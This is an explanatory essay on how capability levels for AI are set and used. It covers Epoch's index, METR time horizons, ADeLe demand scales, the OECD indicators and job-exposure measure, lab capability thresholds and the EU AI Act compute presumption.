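3. Each panellist reads from the front and places a bookmark where this person's chance of answering correctly drops below a set rate, usually 67 per cent.
4. The organisers use IRT to find the ability at which a person has a 67 per cent chance on the question at the bookmark.
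5. The panellists discuss their bookmarks and place them again. The median becomes the cut score.

A bookmark panellist makes one judgement per level, while an Angoff panellist makes one per question.

Both methods require judgements that people find difficult. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on a science test. The predictions weren't very accurate, and they were worse for borderline pupils than for the whole class. Jaeger (1989), in *Certification of Student Competence*, reviewed 32 comparisons of methods and found that the stricter method typically failed more than twice as many people as the more lenient one.

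Bookmark panels also have trouble adjusting to changes in the success rate. If the organisers raise it from 67 to 80 per cent, panellists should move their bookmarks to easier questions and end up with the same cut score. The US National Research Council tried several rates when it set levels for an adult literacy survey. It reported in *Measuring Literacy* (2005) that panellists did not move their bookmarks far enough, so higher rates tended to produce higher cut scores.

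Either method could put levels on Epoch's index, with benchmarks in place of questions. Suppose a panel has to decide what a system at the bottom of level 4 should score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a discrimination of 0.1. If the panellists' average answer is 60 per cent, the cut score on the index is 154. If their individual answers range from 45 to 75 per cent, their cut scores range from 148 to 161, a spread equal to about 11 months of recent progress.

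No panel seems to have published cut scores for the index in this way. One obstacle is that panellists would have to imagine a borderline AI system. A teacher can assume that a borderline pupil who solves the hard questions will also solve the easy ones, but AI models often fail tasks that people find easy.

### Half a year's difference from the success rate

Even if a panel agrees on everything else, it has to choose a success rate. Suppose that a level requires success on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a discrimination of 0.1. Epoch's formula gives the boundary as

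C = 150 + ln(rate / (1 − rate)) / 0.1.

At 50 per cent, the logarithm is zero and the boundary is 150. At 67 per cent, the boundary is 150 + 0.708 / 0.1, or about 157. The table also includes the rates used in PISA and the older literacy survey. The delays assume that the best models gain 14.5 index points a year, in line with recent progress.

| Success rate | Boundary | Delay in reaching the level |
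|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 150.0 | None |
| 62 per cent | 154.9 | 4 months |
| 67 per cent | 157.1 | 6 months |
| 80 per cent | 163.9 | 11 months |

Two organisations using the same data and the same benchmark could therefore announce the same milestone half a year apart. The gap would be smaller on a benchmark that separates models more sharply. Raising the required score from 50 to 67 per cent raises the boundary by 3.4 points on ARC-AGI, which has a discrimination of 0.21, and by 8.9 points on WeirdML.

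The success rate also determines which models are too close to a boundary to classify confidently. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, from 159.0 to 164.9, is entirely above a boundary of 157.1 but includes 163.9.

Faster progress shortens the delay without moving the boundaries. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, measured on the company's own index. If all the leading models improved that much faster, they would gain the seven points in about three months.

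The right success rate depends on what the level is for, so statistics can't determine it. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might choose a low rate, since an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. A hospital might consider even 80 per cent far too low.

### Human groups on Epoch's scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (March 2026) relates the scale to human expertise without a panel. The lab collected published scores of people on the same benchmarks, sorted the people into groups, and entered each group into Ho and colleagues' table as if it were another AI model. The formula then gave each group a capability score.

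| Group | Capability | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | Mostly crowd workers, on three benchmarks |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | Graduates and students outside their own field, on four benchmarks |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | Two groups of PhD-level scientists on one benchmark; one estimated score on another |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | Teams of mathematicians; a measure of agreement among finance experts |
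| Top Performer | 4.53 | One mathematician; the best player on a geography benchmark |

These numbers are on the paper's original scale, not the later index. GPT-5 scored 2.81 in the lab's version, which puts it between a single expert and a committee. An index score of 150 would then mean performing slightly better than a PhD-level specialist on technical exam questions and slightly worse than a team of specialists.

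By this measure, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab concluded that leading models had passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It forecast that they would reach the Top Performers level in October 2027, with a 95 per cent interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

That interval looks too narrow for the data behind it. The five groups rest on 14 scores, and the top group, the committee, rests on two. One comes from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who got 90 per cent on a set of competition problems. The lab entered this as a score on the hardest level of the set, although the medallist had attempted problems from every level. The committee's other figure, 79.6 per cent for finance, is how often experts agreed with each other, not a test score.

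Even good measurements of human performance can differ. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, one group of specialists got 81.2 per cent right and another got 69.7 per cent. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 0.1, those scores are about 6 index points apart, or five months of progress.

The most serious problem is that some tasks are easy for people and hard for models. The formula estimates a benchmark's difficulty mainly from AI results, so it rates common-sense puzzles as hard and scores people highly for solving them. When the lab included every benchmark, average people scored higher than domain experts. The experts had mostly taken hard science tests, which average people were never given.

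The lab dealt with this by removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, and the expected order then appeared. Removing them is reasonable if the aim is to compare technical knowledge, but it makes the order of the groups partly a result of the selection. It also excludes many of the tasks on which people are still ahead. One reader objected that models can't have passed the average human, since average humans still have jobs. The lab replied that its labels apply only to closed questions under test conditions, but a policy maker who sees "Domain Expert" on a chart could easily miss that.

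The mapping uses scores from real people where a panel would imagine a borderline person. It still takes judgement to decide which benchmarks count and how to sort people into groups. For example, in the next version of the mapping, the lab moved the Olympiad medallist from Top Performer to Domain Expert.

### Four scales instead of one

The lab finished that version at the end of August 2026. It replaces the single scale with four, so each model and human group gets four ability scores. The lab also restored the benchmarks that are easy for people, corrected for guessing, and increased the number of human groups to nine.

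The lab named each scale after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The name "fluid intelligence" comes from abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, "scientific knowledge and reasoning" mostly from science exams, "agentic capabilities" from long tasks such as fixing software, and "legacy QA" from older question-and-answer tests.

| Scale | Leading models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human group | None needed |
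| Agentic capabilities | About level with skilled generalists | Above committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Above average people, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027 |
| Legacy QA | Unknown | None |

The science result mostly reflects how much models can remember. On one chemistry benchmark, the best model scored 81 per cent and specialists with PhDs scored 43, but no chemist knows the whole field. The lab also points out that passing such a test is different from doing science. On legacy QA, people seem to be ahead only because nobody has run the best models on the tests that define the scale.

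Four scales predicted scores the lab had held back much better than one scale, so the extra detail seems to be real. But only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many combinations of abilities fit such sparse data equally well, so the lab had to add assumptions before repeated runs would produce the same four scales.

One of these assumptions is that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. This rules out the strange ranking of March in advance. The other assumption favors rating each new model in a product line above the one before. New models usually are better, but this gives a developer's latest model some credit for improvement before anyone has tested it properly.

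Even with both assumptions, the ten runs produced two different results. Six placed the leading models above average people on fluid intelligence, and four placed them below. Those four also placed the human groups much lower on agentic capabilities, so that models would soon pass all of them. Both results fit the scores equally well, and the dates in the table come from the six runs in the majority. Human scores on more of the benchmarks would help settle which result is right, as would requiring every new benchmark to include scores from a few defined groups of people.

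### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon avoids this problem by basing difficulty on human completion times from the start. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software and AI research. The shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, take a person seconds. One of the longest, making a financial testing program run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. For most of the tasks, the measure of difficulty is the average time taken by the skilled professionals who attempted the task and succeeded.

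AI models then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The curve is the same as Epoch's, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. Epoch has to infer difficulty from AI scores, but METR measures it by timing people, so a model's time horizon doesn't depend on which other models METR has tested.

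The result is also much easier to explain. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so it could do about half of the tasks that take a professional that long. Readers still have to remember that this horizon is for 50 per cent success. Horizons at 80 per cent success are four to six times shorter, or about 20 minutes for o3. If they are five times shorter, o3's horizon at 67 per cent success is about 48 minutes. With horizons doubling every four months, choosing 67 per cent instead of 50 delays a milestone by nearly five months, which is about the same delay as on Epoch's index.

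The human times depend on which people METR measures. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix real problems in METR's own software than the people who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. Horizons based on those times would therefore be much too long for a manager judging whether AI could replace an experienced member of staff.

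The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some spatial puzzles take people moments and defeat AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people a very long time. METR (2026) found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so a model with a horizon of several hours in programming may have one of only minutes when it has to click through an office program.

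Even within METR's tasks, equal steps in time aren't always equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, using item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for AI and comparing this with how long it takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Levels set at one minute, ten minutes and two hours would be very unevenly spaced in difficulty.

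### Where the time horizon loses precision

METR's method works best when a model passes some tasks and fails others of similar length. By 2026, few tasks were hard enough for the best models to fail. METR (2026) describes an expanded set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more and none took more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. A scale in human hours, like one in index points, can also saturate.

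The uncertainty was large even below that limit, with error bars usually running from half the estimate to double it. The choice of curve adds more uncertainty, because the standard curve is sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. According to METR (2026), other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 10 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 2 hours might therefore have horizons of 6.5 and 4 hours under another curve. A level boundary set between 6.5 and 10 hours on the first measure, or between 2 and 4 hours on the second, would be hard to apply to that model.

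*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of longer tasks that METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the times for the much longer new tasks are estimates. Experts had already estimated the times for 29 per cent of the older tasks, so the longest horizons will probably depend even more on expert judgement.

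*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes another way to avoid timing people on every new benchmark. It estimates difficulty from models' results, as Epoch does, then converts it into hours using tasks with known human times. This would be cheap, but it assumes that the conversion also holds for untimed tasks. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian report between 2 and 30 minutes is a reason for caution, and they warn that there could be others among tasks longer than a day.

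METR's new set also includes work that a computer can't mark. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The time horizon mostly covers work with a clear right answer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the time horizon badly overstates what models can do in real research, based on figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. METR's method doesn't need expert judgement to rate a task's difficulty, at least where someone has timed the task, but METR still chooses the tasks, professionals, success rate and curve.

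### Rating what each question demands

Measuring a task's difficulty by time reduces everything that makes it hard to one number. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, use 18 scales instead. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. For each scale, the team wrote a rubric that describes demands from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level.

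The raters here judge questions, not AI systems. A question about where a girl will look for a marble moved without her knowledge could be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic. The team had GPT-4o apply the 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. This would have taken people years, since one person usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate just 50 questions on one rubric.

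To measure a model's ability, the team ran it on the rated questions and plotted its success rate against the level of demand on each scale. To keep other demands from distorting the result, they counted a question at level 3 for logic only if none of its other demands was above 3. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. One small DeepSeek model scored 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. It correctly answered 90.5 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems that typically demand levels 2 and 1, and 13.3 per cent of a set of olympiad problems that mostly demand levels 4 and 5.

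Each level is meant to represent the same difficulty for people on every scale. Roughly one person in 10 should be able to solve a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. This would give a score of 4 a much clearer meaning than an index score of 150. But these proportions are expert estimates. The team used them as a rule of thumb when writing the rubrics and hasn't checked them by testing large samples of people.

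### How well the ratings hold up

Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings on 900 questions, with three of them rating each one. They then discussed the questions on which they were two or more levels apart, in a version of the Delphi method, and settled the rest by majority vote. The team measured agreement with an index called rWG:

rWG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings).

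The five people's agreement averaged 0.83 before their discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 on one scale. Researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good.

These figures are less impressive than they look because the random baseline assumes that raters choose equally among all six levels. Raters who knew only that a question was somewhere between levels 1 and 3, and picked one of those three at random, would still average about 0.77. The raters also belonged to the team that designed the scales, so outsiders might agree less. A test with independent raters and a measure such as Cohen's kappa would be more convincing.

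The ratings predict results, which is the better evidence. For each of 15 models, the team trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Score using the ratings | Score of a language model trained on the question text |
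|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | About 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | Much lower than on familiar tasks |

The advantage appears on unfamiliar material, where it is most useful. An average benchmark score can't predict which questions a model will answer correctly, since it gives every question the same chance of success. GPT-4o, which was also the rater, was the most predictable of the 15 models, at 0.88. Its ratings may partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular, although the team got similar results overall when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating.

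The ratings also show that each of the 20 benchmarks either missed some ability its makers claimed to test or tested others as well. For example, MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but its questions mainly demand careful reading of long patient notes, so an index that counts it as a medical benchmark would partly measure attention.

Unlike a score on Epoch's index, a model's ability on these scales stays the same when new models come out. Zhou and colleagues (the ADeLe Team) consider their method more robust than the OECD's because it derives levels from test results instead of having experts assign them. They accept that the OECD's approach is simpler and may suit policy makers. The two methods could be combined by having the OECD's experts rate the demands of test questions and then using models' results to set their levels.

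People still choose the 18 scales, write the rubrics and decide that succeeding half the time is enough. The scales also need harder questions. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and some abilities were already measured above level 5, where the team had very few questions. Today's models would probably be beyond the top of several scales, so their levels would depend on the shape of the fitted curve until someone writes descriptions and questions for levels 6 and 7.

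## How the two methods have kept pace and been used in decisions since 2024

Since late 2024, the OECD and Epoch AI have updated their scales at very different speeds. The table gives the main dates and lists Epoch's scores under the month each model came out.

| Date | OECD | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Experts finalise the ratings | |
| December 2024 | | o1 scores about 143 |
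| June 2025 | Ratings come out in beta form | |
| August 2025 | | GPT-5 scores 150 |
| Early 2026 | Planned date of the first update | |
| May 2026 | Paper comparing AI with occupations | |
| June 2026 | | Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 |
| September 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra scores 167 |

Epoch's top score rose by about 24 points in 21 months, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that anchor the scale.

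The OECD had planned a regular cycle of updates. Its staff would watch for better results on the benchmarks linked to each scale, search the literature for new benchmarks, and turn both into statements about AI's current level. A network of AI researchers and psychologists would then check these statements. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists two priorities for 2026: keeping the indicators up to date and linking them to job tasks.

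Work on the second priority led to a paper in May. That paper was still the newest publication on the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page in June 2026. No updated ratings seem to have appeared by December, so the public ratings are 25 months old. Part of the delay may be deliberate, since the OECD wants feedback and a systematic procedure for updates before it releases a first full version.

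An old rating may still be correct because the levels are broad. Robots may have become faster since 2024, for example, but still handle only simple objects. The problem-solving rating is probably the most out of date, because the experts settled it just before reasoning models became common. Without an update, readers can't tell which of the nine ratings still hold.

### A monthly survey of experts

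The OECD also planned to recruit a standing panel in 2025 and survey it every month from 2026. The questions would cover abilities that public benchmarks don't assess, so the OECD could notice early when researchers began making progress on them. No results seem to have appeared yet.

The model for this survey is the University of Chicago's panel of economists, who state how far they agree with a short claim and how confident they are. Chicago publishes every answer under the economist's name. If the OECD did the same, outsiders could see who disagreed about a rating, which they can't do with the main 2025 report. They could also check over time whose answers proved right.

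A monthly survey would be fast, but it would cover the abilities with the least published evidence, where the OECD's earlier panels disagreed most. Short, precise statements should help, because "A robot can unload an ordinary household dishwasher without breaking anything" leaves less room for interpretation than "AI has reached level 4 for manipulation". The panel would also need to know whether the robot must succeed in any kitchen or only in one it has practised in.

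### How soon a new model gets a score

OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked it within days, and Epoch gave it a score of 167 before the end of the month.

Astra is a favourable case, though, because many people want to test a leading company's flagship model. The four usable benchmark results that Epoch requires may take much longer to appear for a smaller developer's model, or may never appear. If a company restricts access to a new model, independent testers may have to wait, and the first results will come mostly from the company.

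Early scores are also less precise because they average fewer results. If each result is typically off by 4 index points, a score based on four results is typically off by 2 points, or about seven weeks of progress at recent rates. With 16 results, the typical error falls to 1 point.

Missing results distort a score more when they are not missing at random. If a company reports only its model's best four results at launch, the model's early score will be too high and will fall as independent testers add the rest. Epoch's recalculations can also change the scores of older models, as with GPT-5 nano, although o1's score rose by only 0.4 points between two editions.

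National statistical offices publish a provisional figure for economic growth and revise it when more data arrive. Epoch could similarly mark a model's first score as provisional until the model has results on, say, ten benchmarks. Epoch could then still publish scores quickly while warning readers that they may soon change.

Benchmark statistics can also be updated quickly only for abilities that someone can test with software. Epoch AI can add a programming benchmark to its index in days, but the index contains no evidence about whether a robot can dress a patient. To assess abilities like that, governments still depend on the OECD's two-year-old rating or on a new panel.

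### Subtracting AI's level from a job's

The OECD has nevertheless used its ratings to measure how exposed occupations are to AI. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure*, published in May 2026, compares AI's level in each of the nine domains with the level an occupation requires. The difference is the occupation's capability gap. A small gap means that AI is close to having the abilities the job needs, so the job is more exposed.

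The OECD describes the measure as a comparison with "current" AI. When the paper came out, the only ratings the OECD had published described AI as of November 2024, 18 months earlier, so the measure almost certainly uses those.

Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that the measure covers roughly 900 occupations. The table combines that article's figures for broad occupational groups with those in *In Italia c'è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell'AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026), an analysis of the same paper by the Italian newspaper Il Foglio.

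| Occupational group | Capability gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Arts, sports and media | 4.2 |
| Management | 5.5 |
| Health professionals | 5.7 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Law | 5.8 |
| Community and social services | 6.4 |

These numbers must be totals over several domains. The scales stop at level 5 and AI is at level 2 or 3 on all of them, so it can't fall short by more than three levels on any one. The calculation is presumably

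total gap = sum over the nine domains of (required level − AI's level), counting only domains where AI falls short.

If surpluses counted as well, AI's good eyesight could cancel out its poor social skills, and many simple jobs would have negative gaps.

On the 2024 ratings, a job that required level 5 in every domain would have a gap of 23. Even social services have a gap of only 6.4, or an average of about 0.7 levels per domain. The OECD's raters evidently thought that most jobs require far less than the highest human ability. AI can therefore be well behind people on every scale and still be close to what a billing clerk needs.

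The small gaps also make the results sensitive to changes in AI's abilities. According to Wealth Professional, a one-level rise in AI's cognitive abilities would extend exposure from clerical work to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. The OECD presents this as a scenario, but the ratings date from 2024, so some of it may already have happened.

### A teacher's task, one level at a time

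The OECD worked through one example in 2025, before it had built the measure. *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* considers a teacher who adapts lessons and materials to pupils' different needs. The OECD judged that this task requires level 5 for language, to explain things clearly to children from different backgrounds, and level 5 for social interaction, to build rapport and respond to emotions. It judged that the task also requires level 4 for problem solving, to work out why a pupil or a whole class isn't following. The OECD called these judgements tentative.

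With AI at levels 3, 2 and 2, the gaps are two, three and two levels. The table shows how changing a level affects the total.

| Case | Language | Social interaction | Problem solving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD's original levels | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| AI's language at level 2 instead of 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| AI's language at level 4 instead of 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| AI one level higher in all three domains | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
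| Task requires one level less in all three | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The last two rows are identical, so a total of 4 could mean either that AI had made large advances or that a different group of raters thought teaching was slightly easier. A reader who sees only the narrower gap can't tell which happened. The OECD should therefore keep the job levels fixed when it updates the AI levels, and report changes in each separately.

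The example also fits poorly with the published results. The task has a gap of 7 on three domains, while education jobs as a group have a gap of 5.8 on all nine. This may be partly because the task is one of the hardest teachers do and the group may include less demanding jobs. But the raters behind the 2026 figures probably also gave teaching lower levels than the OECD did in 2025.

A single level matters even more for clerical work. The experts' decision on language models was close. If they had chosen level 2, and if every clerical job needs at least level 3 language, the gap for office support would be 1.8 instead of 0.8. It would still be the smallest gap in the table, but the claim that AI has all the abilities some clerks need would no longer hold.

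Adding up the gaps also treats every step on every scale as equally large, even though the scales only rank the levels. Two jobs with a total gap of 2 can face different technologies, such as language models for a data entry clerk and robots and computer vision for a warehouse worker. The OECD acknowledges this by calling exposure multidimensional. A training agency deciding which courses to offer would find the nine separate gaps more useful than the total.

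### Who rated the jobs

Judging what a job requires also depends on expert ratings, with the same difficulties as rating AI capabilities. In 2025, the OECD planned to survey people who know particular jobs well and then use "AI-based techniques and statistical inference" to extend their answers to every occupation. The job descriptions would come from O*NET, an American database of about 900 occupations, and its European counterpart.

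If the OECD kept to this plan, software produced many of the job ratings by generalising from a smaller number of human ones. That would make the measure quick to update and give similar jobs similar levels, but it would also spread any mistake in the original survey to hundreds of other occupations. The OECD could check the software's ratings by having job experts rate some occupations the survey didn't cover, without seeing the software's answers, and publishing how often the two sets of ratings agree to within one level.

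Job databases may also omit the abilities that AI lacks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that O*NET's list of skills focuses on those that differ between adult workers and leaves out abilities that nearly all adults share, because employers can take them for granted. An advertisement for a filing clerk, for example, doesn't ask for someone who can remember yesterday's instructions or notice that a colleague is joking.

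This could make the gaps for simple jobs look too small. The OECD's nine scales include memory and social interaction, so its raters could add these basic requirements, but only if they thought of them while reading a description that didn't mention them. The paper proposes breaking each role into tasks and rating each task for the abilities it demands, including the basic ones. An evaluator would describe people and AI systems using the same abilities, then compare each profile with the task's demands.

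### From a gap to a headline

The OECD warned that a small gap is not a forecast of job losses. It said costs, regulation, how tasks are organised and the choices societies make also matter, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. *Workers’ exposure to AI*, a research brief from the International Labour Organization, makes the same point about exposure measures in general. They describe what AI could technically automate, whether or not doing so would be profitable.

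Others have drawn stronger conclusions. Wealth Professional wrote that the gap for office workers had "effectively closed". Il Foglio applied the OECD's method to Italian employment figures and estimated that about 1.8 million workers were exposed, including 800,000 in general office administration and 337,000 in secretarial roles. The newspaper added that these people were not about to lose their jobs, and that only 16.4 per cent of Italian firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025.

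The figure of 1.8 million therefore depends on a series of judgements. A few experts placed AI on nine scales in 2024, other raters or their software placed jobs on the same scales, and a journalist decided which Italian occupations matched the American ones. An error in the first step affects everything after it, but a newspaper reader would have no reason to suspect that the figure depended on a close decision about language models.

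The OECD is responsible for the levels. A trade union that thinks it has rated secretaries' work too low can compare the job with the published descriptors and argue for a higher level, but has no formal way to make the OECD reconsider. Governments are responsible for how they use the levels. The OECD said in 2025 that the beta ratings were suitable for pilot studies, so a ministry that bases its training budget on them should commission its own check first.

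### Anthropic's staff as a panel

AI laboratories use levels for more urgent decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written policies that name dangerous capabilities and call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. That point is called a capability threshold, and it is in effect a boundary between levels. The company has to decide, often within weeks, whether a new model has crossed it.

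Anthropic publishes its reasoning in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had saturated most of the automated tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 people surveyed thought that better tools could enable the model to replace such a researcher within three months.

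Unlike the OECD's panels, these raters used the model every day and knew exactly what the job involved. But there were only 16 of them. Even if they were a random sample, up to 17 per cent of similar staff could hold the opposite view, because 16 people drawn from such a group would all say no about 5 per cent of the time.

The staff also shared an employer with an interest in the answer, since crossing the threshold would have meant more safeguards and perhaps a delay. They may have had similar blind spots for more innocent reasons too, because people who work with a model all day notice its failures and may get used to what it does well. Asking some outside researchers to use the model for a few weeks and answer the same question would show whether this matters.

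### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

In its system cards, Anthropic also considers whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research and whether this acceleration has lasted. This seems easier to measure than whether a model can replace a person. Anthropic can check whether its models' scores have started to rise more steeply on its internal index, apparently adapted from Epoch's.

METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up on this index. This is hard to distinguish from a doubling, because the estimate depends on which benchmarks the index includes, where the analyst places the start of the acceleration, and how reliable the newest scores are. Ho and colleagues' simulations also produced false alarms, which is another reason for caution.

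Even a clear doubling wouldn't settle the question, because the index doesn't show what caused it. A company's models may improve faster because it bought more computing power or because its researchers had a good idea. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that progress on its index had sped up, but attributed this to advances by its human researchers rather than to help from AI. The statistical result showed the company what to investigate, but the decision again depended on what its staff said.

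Whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold can depend as much on the threshold's wording as on the evidence. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because helping a capable group with known methods is different from helping it create something new. Still, a critic could reasonably ask how much help would have been enough to cross the threshold.

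### Claude rates Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published another measure, the R&D Automation Index. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the work and people supervise. The estimated share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic pointed out that its own models rated the work.

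Models can rate thousands of pieces of work every month, which no panel could do, but Claude may rate Claude too generously. A small bias can have a large effect because the index counts how much work is above a boundary. Suppose a fifth of all the work is close enough to the boundary to go either way, and the raters place half of that fifth above it. Stricter raters who placed none of it above the boundary would report 16 per cent instead of 26.

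The rise since February is probably more reliable than either figure, provided that Anthropic used the same raters and instructions throughout. If it switched to a newer model as rater, the switch could account for part of the rise. Anthropic could test this by having staff who don't know the models' ratings judge a random sample of each month's work.

The index also helps to interpret the question of a twofold acceleration. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. On these assumptions, Claude would need to lead half of the work for progress to double. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also speeds up work that people lead and may do experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for. It could also be smaller if the remaining work is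 a bottleneck.

### When a company can't rule out a threshold

OpenAI has sometimes acted before it knew whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level and a more serious "Critical" one. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused any internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

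The "High" level for GPT-5.3-Codex was a decision about safeguards under uncertainty, so citing it as evidence of what the model could do would be a mistake. Similarly, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them.

The case for this approach is that the two possible mistakes are not equally costly. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold. A company should apply the stronger safeguards if

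p × cost of missing a dangerous model > (1 − p) × cost of restricting a safe one.

If missing a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as acting needlessly, the company should act once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. A model just above that level is still probably safe, so an expert panel asked whether it had crossed the threshold would rightly say no. Panels that advise on thresholds should therefore estimate a probability instead of voting yes or no.

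The approach works less well when a company can't rule anything out. As models saturate the tests, every new model might receive the highest level, and the levels would no longer distinguish between them. A company also has to decide for itself what counts as ruling something out, and a strict standard puts it at a disadvantage in a competitive market.

In each of these cases, the company that built the model makes the judgement and bears the burden of a cautious answer. Outsiders can criticise a system card, but they usually can't repeat the staff survey, inspect the private benchmarks or test the model before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. These evaluators could see the evidence in time to object. What they can achieve will depend on whether they may publish their disagreements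 and whether anyone has to respond.

### Levels in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority the final decision on a model's level. The law has one category for the most powerful general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", so its scale has a single boundary. Developers of models in this category must test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

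A model belongs in the category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure this directly, so the Act starts with a presumption. It applies to any model whose developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token of text, so a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about

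6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just above the limit.

Computing power is a crude measure of capability, but developers know it in advance, which is a major advantage over panels and benchmarks. Even Epoch's index can't score a model before it is trained. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the computing limit or learning that it will, which can be before the model exists.

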